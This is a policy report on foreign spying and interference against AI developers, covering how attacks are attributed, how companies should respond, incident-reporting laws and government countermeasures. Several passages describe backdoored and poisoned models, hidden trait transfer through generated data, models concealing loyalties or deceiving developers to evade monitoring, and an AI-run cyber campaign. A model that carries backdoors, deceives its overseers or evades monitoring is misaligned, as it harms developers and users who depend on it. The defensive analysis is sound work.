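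A tool found in an attack is weaker evidence of who was responsible if the tool is public. Suppose the other evidence gives a 50% probability that a particular Chinese group was responsible. If investigators then find a private tool that is 50 times more likely to appear in that group's attacks than in others, the probability rises to 98%. If they instead find a public tool that is only twice as likely to appear in the group's attacks, it rises to 67%. These ratios are invented for illustration.

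A tool's origin can be misleading evidence of who used it. Hackers stole an attack method called EternalBlue from the US National Security Agency and published it in April 2017. Within three months, it had been used in two destructive attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya. EternalBlue's origin alone would have suggested American responsibility, but the US government blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya. Both countries denied responsibility.

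But attackers who use a commercial model may leave records with the company that runs it. The company can see the operator's instructions, which may reveal intentions that the victims could only guess at. OpenAI's transcripts also helped explain the Hugging Face break-in. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a campaign against about 30 organisations in which Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but its report did not include the addresses or malware samples that would have let outsiders test that conclusion.

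An attacker can avoid this scrutiny by running an openly available model on private computers. The provider then has no transcripts, and investigators must again rely on the servers and any traces the intruder left on the victim's network.

AI also improves analysis, which offsets part of the loss. It can compare new malware with huge collections of older samples, and it may find contradictions like the one in Olympic Destroyer more quickly. Intercepts and human sources should also keep most of their value, because someone still has to choose the target, pay for the operation and receive what it steals. On balance, AI probably makes attribution harder for victims and independent researchers, who depend most on technical traces, and should matter less to large intelligence agencies. If so, more attributions will rest on evidence the public can't see.

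### Why governments keep evidence secret

A government that publishes an intercepted message reveals which channel it is monitoring, and the target can then change its codes. If the government publishes information from an informant, the target can look for that person, who may be imprisoned or killed. Prosecutors may also hold back evidence to protect a continuing investigation, and diplomats may prefer to raise an accusation privately.

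Withholding evidence makes it harder to persuade anyone who doesn't already trust the accuser. When hackers attacked Sony Pictures in November 2014, the FBI blamed North Korea within a month. It cited similarities to malware and servers used in earlier attacks, and said it was withholding some evidence to protect its sources. Several security experts were unconvinced, and some suspected a former employee. In January 2015, the FBI's director, James Comey, said the hackers had sometimes forgotten to hide their real IP addresses, which only North Korea used. Even if the FBI was right from the beginning, outsiders couldn't examine the detailed case until 2018, almost four years after the attack, when American prosecutors published a complaint of more than 170 pages that set out much of the technical evidence. North Korea denies involvement.

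The same standard applies to accusations against the United States. In April 2025, police in the Chinese city of Harbin offered rewards for information about three alleged NSA operatives, whom they accused of cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games. The police released little evidence that outsiders could use to connect the three to the attacks. China could have secret evidence too, but foreign observers have no more reason to accept its unsupported claims than Chinese observers have to accept Washington's.

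International rules put limited pressure on governments to reveal more. In 2015, a group of experts from 20 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed at the United Nations that accusations that a state has committed wrongful acts should be substantiated. The agreement isn't binding and doesn't specify how much evidence to publish.

A government gives away the least by publishing evidence when the other side already knows how its operation failed. In 2018, Dutch officials caught four Russian military intelligence officers with hacking equipment near the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. They later released photographs of the men and their equipment, along with a taxi receipt for a trip from near an intelligence barracks in Moscow to the airport. Anyone could then examine the receipt, although Russia said the men had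 been on a routine visit.

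## What should a company do when it suspects interference?

American prosecutors took almost four years to publish their full case over the Sony attack, but a company that suspects interference has to act within hours, usually without knowing whether the cause is a spy, a bug or an AI system. It can begin with steps that do little harm if the suspicion is wrong, and wait for better evidence before doing anything expensive or hard to reverse.

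### The first hours, days and weeks

In the first hours, the company should save evidence. Staff should stop the automatic deletion of logs, camera footage and old checkpoints. They should copy the memory of affected machines before anyone switches them off, because some malware exists only in memory. If they find a hidden device, they should photograph it in place and keep a record of everyone who handles it, so that a court can trust it as evidence.

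A company that suspects interference should tell few people. The intruder may be reading the company's email and chat, so the response team needs phones and laptops that have never been on the company's network. The team should also leave out anyone who runs the affected systems until it has some reason to trust them. This makes the investigation harder, because those people understand the systems best and an outside security firm can only partly replace them.

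The company can then limit the possible damage without revealing its suspicion. For example, it can lower the cap on outbound traffic or bring forward a routine review of everyone's access. It can also pause a training run for a few hours without causing alarm, since large runs stop several times a day anyway. In a 2020 advisory, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand warned against repairing machines before investigators have copied their data. They also warned against blocking the attacker's servers or resetting passwords too early, because this alerts the intruder.

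Within days, the company should normally call the authorities, usually the FBI in the United States. OpenAI did not call the FBI about an intruder in 2023. FBI agents can get warrants for a suspect's private accounts, which an employer has no right to search, and they may recognise a server from another case. The company gives up some control by calling, because investigators may want it to leave a suspect in place.

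Over the following weeks, investigators find out what else the intruder touched. They list every machine the stolen account logged in to and replace every password and key stored there. At an AI developer, they also have to check the weights, checkpoints, training data, data filters and test results. AI agents need separate attention because they have their own credentials and may keep following an intruder's instructions after staff change their passwords.

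| Step | Suspicion it takes | Cost if there was no interference |
|---|---|---|
| Copy logs and stop automatic deletion | Slight | Storage and a few hours' work |
| Tighten access for everyone | Slight | Slower research |
| Call the FBI | Moderate | Staff time and some loss of control |
| Suspend an employee | Strong, and about that person | Harm to someone innocent |
| Discard weeks of training | Depends on the possible harm | Often many millions of dollars |

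### Watching the intruder or expelling them

Once a company has found an intruder, it can expel them immediately or watch them first. Watching can reveal what they want, what other ways in they have and whom they work for. In 1986, Clifford Stoll, who managed computers at a laboratory in Berkeley, California, noticed a 75-cent error in the accounts and traced it to a hacker. Stoll watched for months and invented files about missile defence to keep the hacker connected long enough for a phone trace. The trace led to Markus Hess in West Germany, who was selling what he found to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. If Stoll had locked Hess out on the first day, investigators might never have discovered his link to the KGB.

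An intruder can keep doing damage while the company watches. In May 2016, the security company CrowdStrike found Russian hackers in the network of the Democratic National Committee, which runs the American Democratic Party. It expelled them in June, after weeks of studying them and preparing a clean system. American investigators later found that the hackers had stolen thousands of emails from the committee's mail server between about 25 May and 1 June. One copy of their malware stayed on the network until about October. Russia denies involvement.

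An intruder with several ways in can return through one the company hasn't found, and will be more careful the second time. Expulsion therefore works best when the company closes every known route and replaces every exposed credential at the same moment. Preparing for this may take days or weeks, so even a company that wants the intruder out immediately often has to watch them for a while.

Whether a developer should keep watching an intruder depends heavily on whether the intruder could copy the weights in the meantime. With outbound traffic capped at one megabit a second, an intruder could take at most 8% of a one-terabyte model in a week. Without a cap, the intruder could copy the whole model within hours. A cap doesn't protect research notes, so if the intruder can reach them, the company should cut off that access or replace the notes with decoys.

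If an intruder is tampering with a training run, the company also has reason to expel them quickly, because each day it spends watching them adds a day of training that it may have to throw away. It could restart from a clean checkpoint elsewhere and keep the corrupted run going as a decoy, but it would then be paying for two runs.

Confronting an insider is the equivalent of expulsion. Twitter confronted Ali Alzabarah about his searches, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. At OpenAI, staff found the first recorder about nine days before the FBI arrested Alfozan. Whether or not the company intended the delay, it produced footage that prosecutors say shows him planting a second recorder, but it may also have given a person under suspicion nine more days in the building. A company in this position can move sensitive meetings to another room, or hold routine ones in the room it is watching.

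### Going back to a trusted checkpoint

A company that suspects tampering looks for the last checkpoint it can trust. Suppose a training run costs $2 million a day and the company saves a checkpoint at the end of each day. Someone tampers with the run on day 40, and staff find out at the end of day 90. If the day-39 checkpoint is clean, the company has to repeat the 51 days of computing from day 40 to day 90, at a cost of $102 million.

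If nobody knows when the tampering started, the company has to choose between paying more and accepting some risk. If it was equally likely to have started on any of the 90 days, the day-45 checkpoint has a 50% chance of being corrupted and the day-9 checkpoint has a 10% chance.

| What investigators know | Restart from the end of | Chance the checkpoint is corrupted | Days to repeat | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
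| It began on day 40 | Day 39 | None | 51 | $102 million |
| It began on day 30 or later | Day 29 | None | 61 | $122 million |
| Nothing | Day 45 | 50% | 45 | $90 million |
| Nothing | Day 9 | 10% | 81 | $162 million |
| Nothing | Day 0 (start again) | None | 90 | $180 million |

If access logs show that the intruder first got in on day 30, the company saves $58 million compared with starting again. Keeping logs costs much less than that, but they are reliable only if the intruder couldn't alter them.

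If investigators know the backdoor's trigger, they can also test the checkpoints to find when the backdoor appeared. They start with the checkpoint from the middle of the run, then test the middle of whichever half must contain the change, and so on. Seven tests are enough for 90 checkpoints. But a model may need to see many poisoned examples before it starts to misbehave, so the last checkpoint that passes may already be partly corrupted. It would be safer to go back to a checkpoint from before the first poisoned example.

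A clean checkpoint is also useless if the company then trains it on the same poisoned data, so staff have to find and remove the poisoned examples first. If these were spread through the data from the start of training, no checkpoint from the run is clean, and starting again makes sense only with better data.

Meanwhile, the company should quarantine every model trained from a suspect checkpoint, along with the data and code those models produced. Banerjee and Aarne imagine an attack on a coding model in which nobody can tell the safe code from the rest by the time the developer finds out, and companies and government agencies end up rewriting years' worth of software. A developer would have the same problem internally if a suspect model had helped write the training code for its successor.

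Reading a suspect model's output may not reveal whether it is safe to use as training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, though the lists never mentioned them. The effect appeared only when both models started from the same or a very similar base model, which is common within one company. A developer therefore needs records of which model produced each piece of training data, so it can discard everything the suspect model produced.

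The company may still decide to keep the model. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that someone planted a backdoor, retraining for $102 million is worthwhile if the backdoor would do more than about $2 billion of harm (102 million ÷ 0.05). Harm on that scale is plausible for a model that writes software for banks and government agencies, but much less so for a small research model. The company will probably underestimate the harm, because its customers would suffer much of it.

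Retraining also takes time. Fifty-one days is roughly a fifth to a quarter of the six-to-nine-month lead that Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic claimed for American models. A developer might reasonably compromise by keeping the suspect model for low-risk work, with another program checking its actions, while a clean model trains.

### Which incidents companies have to report

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The definition includes accessing, changing or copying a frontier model's weights without authorisation, but only if this "results in death or bodily injury".

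New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers less time to report an incident than California's law does. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), developers have 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred or have enough facts to reasonably believe one has. The definition of an incident in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same injury condition as California's. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

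If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would therefore generally have no duty under either law to report it until someone got hurt. The same is true of most backdoors. Both laws make an exception when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that concealed a secret loyalty during testing might qualify, but one with a backdoor that stays inactive until triggered probably would not.

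Both laws also cover harm from a catastrophic risk, including more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Theft usually doesn't qualify, because the loss must result from a model doing one of a few things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The theft of weights worth over $1 billion might count if an AI agent acting alone stole them, but it would not if a human spy did.

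Developers must warn the authorities within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a theft of model weights normally counts as a critical safety incident only after it has led to an injury, so this rule may not cover a theft that is about to cause its first injury.

Legislators had reason to require developers to report only breaches that cause some harm, since the alternative was many reports of minor breaches. But this condition works badly for theft. Nobody can take the weights back, the harm may come a year later, and investigators may never be able to connect an injury to a stolen copy. A duty to report any confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights would produce very few reports and give the authorities time to prepare.

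The European Union's rules go further for companies that have accepted its code of practice. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but its definition of a serious incident also depends on harm. The code, which the European Commission published in July 2025, adds serious cybersecurity breaches and mentions the copying of model weights. Signatories have five days to send an initial report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. A backdoor planted by an intruder would probably count as a breach, but one from poisoned web pages might not, because nobody broke in.

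Listed companies also have duties to investors. A rule adopted by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2023 requires them to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. They can't delay that decision unreasonably. The attorney general can allow them to disclose later if disclosure would seriously threaten national security or public safety. Google's owner, Alphabet, was already listed when Anthropic went public in November 2026.

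| Rules | Deadline | Stolen weights, nobody hurt | Planted backdoor, nobody hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | Generally no duty | Only if the model deceives its developer and so raises catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Generally no duty | As in California |
| EU code of practice | 5 days for a serious breach | Signatories must report | Probably, if an intruder planted it |
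| SEC rule | 4 business days after finding it material | Must disclose if material | Must disclose if material and the attack went through company systems |

The theft of Anthropic's best model would almost certainly be material, but the theft of a few research notes might not be, even if they contained a valuable idea. A company that stays silent must also be careful about what it says elsewhere, because the two state laws forbid large developers from making materially false or misleading claims about how well they follow their published safety frameworks, which have to cover the security of unreleased weights.

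### What developers do now

Developers have recently put more effort into watching their own offices and staff. Constantin, citing a Financial Times investigation published on 24 November 2026, reports that OpenAI hired from the CIA and has closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Its head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent almost 24 years at the FBI, and a former head of the NSA, Paul Nakasone, sits on its board. OpenAI also puts private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules, though this would not stop an employee who had access.

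Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve monitoring staff. In its SEC filing before the share sale, the company warned that people using false identities had applied for jobs and would probably continue to, and that states or competitors might pressure employees after they joined. Meta's laboratory for its most advanced models has a building closed to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

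Unlike most software engineers, former intelligence officers know how states recruit people. But they come from organisations that can vet staff far more intrusively than a company can, and their old methods may not suit a workplace where researchers expect to talk freely.

Some companies have also published security commitments. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI promises to halt development of a model with "critical" capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommends protection in line with RAND's SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research, but notes that one company's precautions do much less good if others don't take them. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stricter protections aimed mainly at criminals and other non-state attackers. Companies can revise their own commitments, and outsiders have few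 ways to check whether they keep them.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller research projects continue. Six weeks is long enough to tighten access or fix known weaknesses, but far too short to reach SL5. The delay is still a more convincing sign of concern than a published promise, because a developer gives up something valuable when it lets a rival train first.

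### Why companies stay silent

A company that reveals a breach may see its share price fall and its customers leave. Staff may start to suspect one another, especially colleagues from the country the press blames. Disclosure can also help the attacker, who learns what the company has noticed.

Companies may also hesitate to report a weakness if the government could respond by taking their product off the market. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) reports that the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June 2026. Anthropic disputed the decision, describing what prompted it as a narrow way around the models' safeguards, and restored access on 30 June. Hersman thinks the episode damaged trust between developers and the government.

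Sharing information about suspected interference can help other companies because attackers reuse their methods. An applicant caught using a false identity at one developer may apply to a competitor the following week. But the victim bears most of the downsides of sharing while its competitors get most of the benefit, so each company has a reason to share less than would be best for all of them.

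A company can limit the downsides of disclosure by sharing evidence without describing the incident. A list of hostile servers, malware fingerprints and forged documents can help others without revealing who was attacked or what the attacker took. Sharing suspicions about named employees requires much more caution.

### A sharing centre for AI developers

Many American industries have an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, through which companies exchange warnings about attacks. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for one for AI. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan assigned this to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the White House's cyber director. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend such a centre, and want developers and national security agencies to share intelligence with each other through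 it.

Progress has been slow. In February 2026, Nick Andersen of the cybersecurity agency CISA described the centre's status as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). In November, Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) reported that the new task force did not include CISA. Experts cited in the article warned that without CISA, the task force might struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators.

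IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using the existing centres instead of creating a new body. IT-ISAC is one of those centres, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its proposal would avoid months of negotiation over membership and rules. The proposal makes most sense for ordinary threats such as stolen passwords and malicious software packages. Poisoned training data and stolen checkpoints concern only a handful of companies, which might speak more openly in a smaller group. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

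In July 2026, the government opened a different kind of exchange, *Gold Eagle*, which the Treasury manages. It collects software flaws that people find with AI and helps decide which to fix first, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. This could indirectly protect developers, who use much of the same software, but its purpose isn't to warn them about spies. An industry group that includes Nvidia has also announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, according to Muncaster's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (2026).

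A presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, comes closer to what developers need. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies, Mondaq reports. The partnerships include threat intelligence, joint exercises in attacking the company's defences, and help with vetting staff. On 8 December, the NSA announced that it was working with AI companies and that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" them (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*).

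Legal protection may matter more than which body runs the exchange. Companies worry that a rival, customer or regulator will use what they share against them. A 2015 law protects companies that share technical data about threats, but Congress has kept it alive through short extensions. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, described one in February that would last only until 30 September 2026. On 8 December, Geller (2026) was still warning that a key law might expire, in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*. DHS has also set up a new council for discussing threats, but without the liability protection its predecessor offered, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. A developer's lawyers could reasonably advise it to say little in such a meeting, even if its security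 team wanted to warn the others.

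## What can governments do, and how sure must they be?

Governments can respond to interference in ways that companies can't, such as arresting a suspect, freezing a foreign company's assets or attacking another country's computers. Some responses need far better evidence than others, because a mistaken attack could kill people, while a mistaken warning wastes a little time.

### A threshold for acting

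Let p be the probability that a foreign state is responsible, B the benefit of a response if it is, and C the harm of the same response if it isn't. On average, responding gains pB and costs (1 − p)C. It is better than doing nothing if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

p > C / (B + C)

If a mistaken response does four times as much harm as a correct one does good (B = 1, C = 4), the government should be more than 80% sure. If the harm is only a quarter of the good (C = 0.25), 20% is enough. The values of C below are invented, but they show how widely the threshold can vary.

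| Response | C, if B is 1 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Privately warn a developer | 0.05 | 5% |
| Help it tighten access and test its defences | 0.25 | 20% |
| Freeze a foreign company's assets | 1 | 50% |
| Disable computers abroad | 4 | 80% |
| Use armed force | 49 | 98% |

Protective steps require little certainty, partly because they are useful even when the suspicion is wrong. If the thief turns out to be a criminal or a disgruntled employee, tighter access controls still help. Many of these steps can also be undone, unlike an air strike. For example, a company can later restore an engineer's access.

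The rule compares a response only with doing nothing, so passing the threshold doesn't make that response the best one. Suppose a severe response has a B of 3 and a C of 12, which also gives a threshold of 80%. At 82% certainty, the severe response gains 0.3 on average (0.82 × 3 − 0.18 × 12), while a mild response with a B of 1 and a C of 0.25 gains about 0.78. If the government can choose only one, it should choose the mild response until it is about 85% sure. Waiting a week for the results of a search warrant may be better still.

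Retaliation is harder to fit into the rule. A guilty state may hit back, which lowers B, and if B falls below zero, even complete certainty doesn't justify responding. The rule also ignores who suffers from a mistake, and officials may give little weight to the harm done to a wrongly accused engineer or a foreign company. The response must also be legal, whatever the value of p.

### Warnings, vetting and testing

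A government can issue a general warning without evidence about any particular person. Steptoe, an American law firm, describes a video in which the FBI's counterintelligence chief, Roman Rozhavsky, explains how foreign intelligence officers now recruit online, using AI-generated personas and fake consulting firms to make the first approach.

A government needs a specific lead to warn a single company, and such a warning can be very effective. After the FBI learned that Xu Yanjun had approached an engineer at GE Aviation, it contacted the company, and the engineer helped lure Xu to Belgium. Police arrested him there in 2018, and an American court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. The main risk is that a warning reveals how the government knew, especially if an infiltrator at the company hears about it.

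Vetting doesn't depend on suspicion either, because it covers everyone in a sensitive job. A government can check intelligence files and foreign records that an employer can't see. But Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two lie-detector tests while spying for Moscow, so a clean result is only modest reassurance. Vetting also takes months and involves questions about people's debts, relationships and relatives abroad.

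Government testers can attack a developer's defences before a foreign state does. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). An earlier draft had asked for 90 days (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026).

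The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a compulsory licence. The NSA uses classified tests of a model's hacking abilities to decide which models the scheme covers. Those tests aren't designed to find backdoors. Government access also gives spies another target, which is presumably why the order requires protection against insiders.

### Prosecution, visas and investment

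Prosecution requires the strongest evidence against an individual, but often no evidence that a state was involved. It can remove an insider from a company and put evidence on the public record. It works less well against foreign officers who stay in their own country. In 2014, the United States charged five members of the Chinese military with hacking American companies, and none has stood trial. Prosecution is also slow, and it may force the government to choose between revealing a secret source and dropping a charge. A failed case can ruin an innocent person's career, as several cases under the China Initiative nearly did.

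Visa restrictions require much less evidence, because officials can apply them to a whole category of people. In 2020, a presidential proclamation barred some Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's military. The State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas by September of that year. Nobody knows how many thefts this prevented, if any. The main drawback, as with excluding people at the hiring stage, is lost talent.

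The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American companies and of land near military sites. The president can block a deal on "credible evidence" that the foreign owner might take action that threatens national security. This is a low standard because it concerns what the owner might do. In 2024, President Biden ordered a Chinese-owned cryptocurrency company to sell its site near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming. According to David Feith's *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, testimony to the House Intelligence Committee by a former White House official, CFIUS had found that the site's foreign equipment could be used for spying. The government didn't have to show that anyone had used it that way.

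Reviews of foreign investment can keep a hostile owner out of a data centre or a start-up, but they do nothing about hackers or bribed employees. They also cost young companies some foreign funding.

### Sanctions and export restrictions

Sanctions let a government punish people it can't arrest. The United States first used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act on 24 February 2026, three years after it became law. The State Department sanctioned Sergey Zelenyuk, a Russian, along with his company, Operation Zero, and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Operation Zero buys and sells ways to exploit software flaws.

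The Treasury acted on the same day under an older order against malicious cyber activity, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero-Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets*. Reuters' *US imposes cyber-related sanctions* (2026) reports that four people and three organisations were sanctioned in all. The stolen secrets were American hacking tools, so the case did not involve an AI developer.

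The act covers foreigners who knowingly take part in or benefit from a significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft is likely to threaten national security, foreign policy or the economy. The government doesn't have to show that a state ordered the theft, so a foreign company that bought stolen weights or training code could face sanctions even if the thief was acting alone. Distillation is a harder case, because a model's answers may not count as trade secrets.

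The government can restrict exports to a foreign company by adding it to the Commerce Department's Entity List, so that American suppliers need a licence to sell it certain technology. Officials need reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the company has acted against American security or foreign policy interests or might do so. The evidence behind both kinds of measure is often classified, so outsiders can't easily check whether officials have chosen the right target.

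The list's record on distillation is discouraging. Z.AI, then called Zhipu, has been on it since January 2025, and American agencies named the company among the alleged distillers in September 2026. Some of the alleged distillation may predate the listing. But the list is meant to control shipments of goods and technology, and a customer can use a model under a false name through a proxy service without receiving a shipment.

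The threat of sanctions once appeared to work better. In September 2015, after reports that the United States was preparing sanctions over commercial hacking, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage. The security company FireEye later reported a sharp fall in Chinese intrusions, though it dated the start of the decline to 2014. China was also reorganising its military and cracking down on corruption, so the threat may explain only part of the decline. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement, which China denied.

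The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* would impose sanctions for extracting abilities from closed-source, American-owned models. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes the procedure. The government would have 180 days to identify the foreign companies responsible and the networks that supply them with fraudulent accounts. It would also have to record any material help from a foreign government, which could fill a large gap in the public evidence. A public list would name the attackers. Commerce officials would vote on adding them to the Entity List, and the president could freeze their assets but wouldn't have to.

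Just Security considers this discretion an advantage, because the president could offer to withhold sanctions if a company stopped distilling. But it also lets the president do nothing easily. Sanctions would place part of the burden on American companies. Cloud providers would have to screen more customers, and companies that have built products on Chinese open models might not know whether they could keep using them. Sanctions can't easily reach other Chinese developers that learn from a distilled model after its maker publishes it.

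The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in April, but it had not become law by July, when the Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) called for changes. The think tank supports the idea but thinks the bill defines extraction too broadly, because the definition relies heavily on breaches of a company's terms of service. A version filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June as a proposed amendment explicitly treats training that follows the owner's terms as legitimate, so a developer could influence what counts as an attack by changing its terms.

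### Accusation, expulsion, cyber operations and force

A public accusation warns other possible victims and helps allies act together, but it needs evidence that the government is willing to defend and, ideally, to publish. If the accusation proves wrong, people will be slower to believe the government's next one. In July 2021, the United States, Britain, the European Union and others jointly condemned the hacking of Microsoft's email software. The United States blamed people linked to China's Ministry of State Security, while the EU said only that the activity came from Chinese territory. China denied involvement.

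A private complaint avoids some of these drawbacks. On 24 April 2026, the day after the White House memo on distillation, the State Department reportedly sent a formal message to Beijing. It also told American diplomats to warn other governments about three Chinese developers.

Expelling diplomats requires no published evidence, because a host country may send them home at any time without giving a reason. In July 2020, the United States closed the Chinese consulate in Houston, calling it a centre for spying and the theft of intellectual property. China rejected the accusation and closed the American consulate in Chengdu. Expulsion can break up a network run by officers with diplomatic cover, but it doesn't affect hackers working from abroad. The other side usually expels diplomats in return, so the first government loses some of its own diplomats and intelligence officers there.

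Some cyber operations do little harm even if the government has blamed the wrong country. In January 2025, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted malware from about 4,200 American computers, with a court's permission. It attributed the malware to hackers paid by the Chinese government, but the computers' owners were better off without it whoever was responsible. A government planning to disable servers abroad needs to be much surer, because the servers may belong to an innocent third party. Such an operation can also expose a hacking tool that took years to develop, and the benefit may last only until the other side buys new machines.

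Armed force is an extreme response even to serious hacking. In May 2019, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers were using, but the two sides were already exchanging fire. No government is publicly known to have attacked another country only for stealing technology. Force can destroy a facility but can't recover copied weights. The main harm is the deaths it causes, followed by the risk of a wider war.

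### What changed in Washington in 2026

At a House Intelligence Committee hearing on 21 July, former officials argued that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026). The Biden White House had already told intelligence officials in October 2024 to improve how they identify and assess foreign threats to American AI (Zafar, *Biden Admin Releases Sweeping Set Of Actions To Protect AI Misuse*). Trump then told agencies in a June 2026 memorandum to guard frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, 2026).

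The measures with the most dramatic names gave the government few known powers to counter foreign interference. On 29 September, Trump signed an order requiring federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). His science adviser got 60 days to draft a legal definition, Stanciuc reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026). A definition could matter later if Congress writes it into law, but it gives agencies no new way to detect spying.

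On the same day, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord with the president. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor and report to an independent board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal duties.

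These checks mainly cover how models behave, including whether they break into systems without permission. They could also expose model subversion, since an outside auditor might notice strange behaviour that staff had missed or hidden. They protect much less against an employee making recordings or a hacker copying checkpoints.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media on 4 October. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge, and said the force would consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Four officials lead it. Trump described the force as coordinating federal work on AI but didn't specify its powers, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Clayton could help the force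 share intelligence with developers, since his office oversees the agencies that collect it. But a coordinating role doesn't by itself give the force authority to inspect a company or order it to improve its security.

### Britain, the European Union and China

British criminal law covers this kind of case more broadly than American law does. The National Security Act 2023 created offences of foreign interference, sabotage and obtaining trade secrets for a foreign power. In trade secrets cases, prosecutors can succeed by showing either that the defendant ought reasonably to have known the work was for a foreign power or that the defendant intended to benefit one. Investors must also notify the government before buying more than 25% of a British company in certain sensitive fields, including AI. These laws matter to frontier AI because Google DeepMind is based in London.

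A British case also shows how diplomacy can complicate a prosecution. In September 2025, prosecutors dropped charges against two men accused of passing information to China, both of whom denied wrongdoing. The charges came under an older law, and prosecutors said the government had not provided the evidence they needed that China was a threat to national security at the time of the alleged offences. The new act removes that requirement, but prosecutors may still need officials to testify about a country that ministers want to trade with.

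The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect both the models and the equipment they run on. American federal law largely lacks such a security duty. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers that breach it up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duty applies whether or not anybody suspects a foreign state, so the Commission can enforce it without establishing who was behind an attack.

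The EU is weaker at responding to a particular state. Its member countries are responsible for counterintelligence, and they must all agree to impose sanctions. The EU first used its cyber sanctions in July 2020, against six people and three organisations from Russia, China and North Korea, for attacks mostly from 2017 and 2018. The rules treat sanctioning a hacker as separate from holding a state responsible, which helps governments agree when they are sure who the hacker is but not who gave the orders.

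China relies more on controlling people. In 2023, it widened its Counter-Espionage Law to cover any documents or data related to national security and interests, and officials can stop people from leaving the country. According to press reports in early 2025, authorities advised leading AI researchers not to visit the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal secrets. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026) cites a report that DeepSeek researchers had to hand in their passports.

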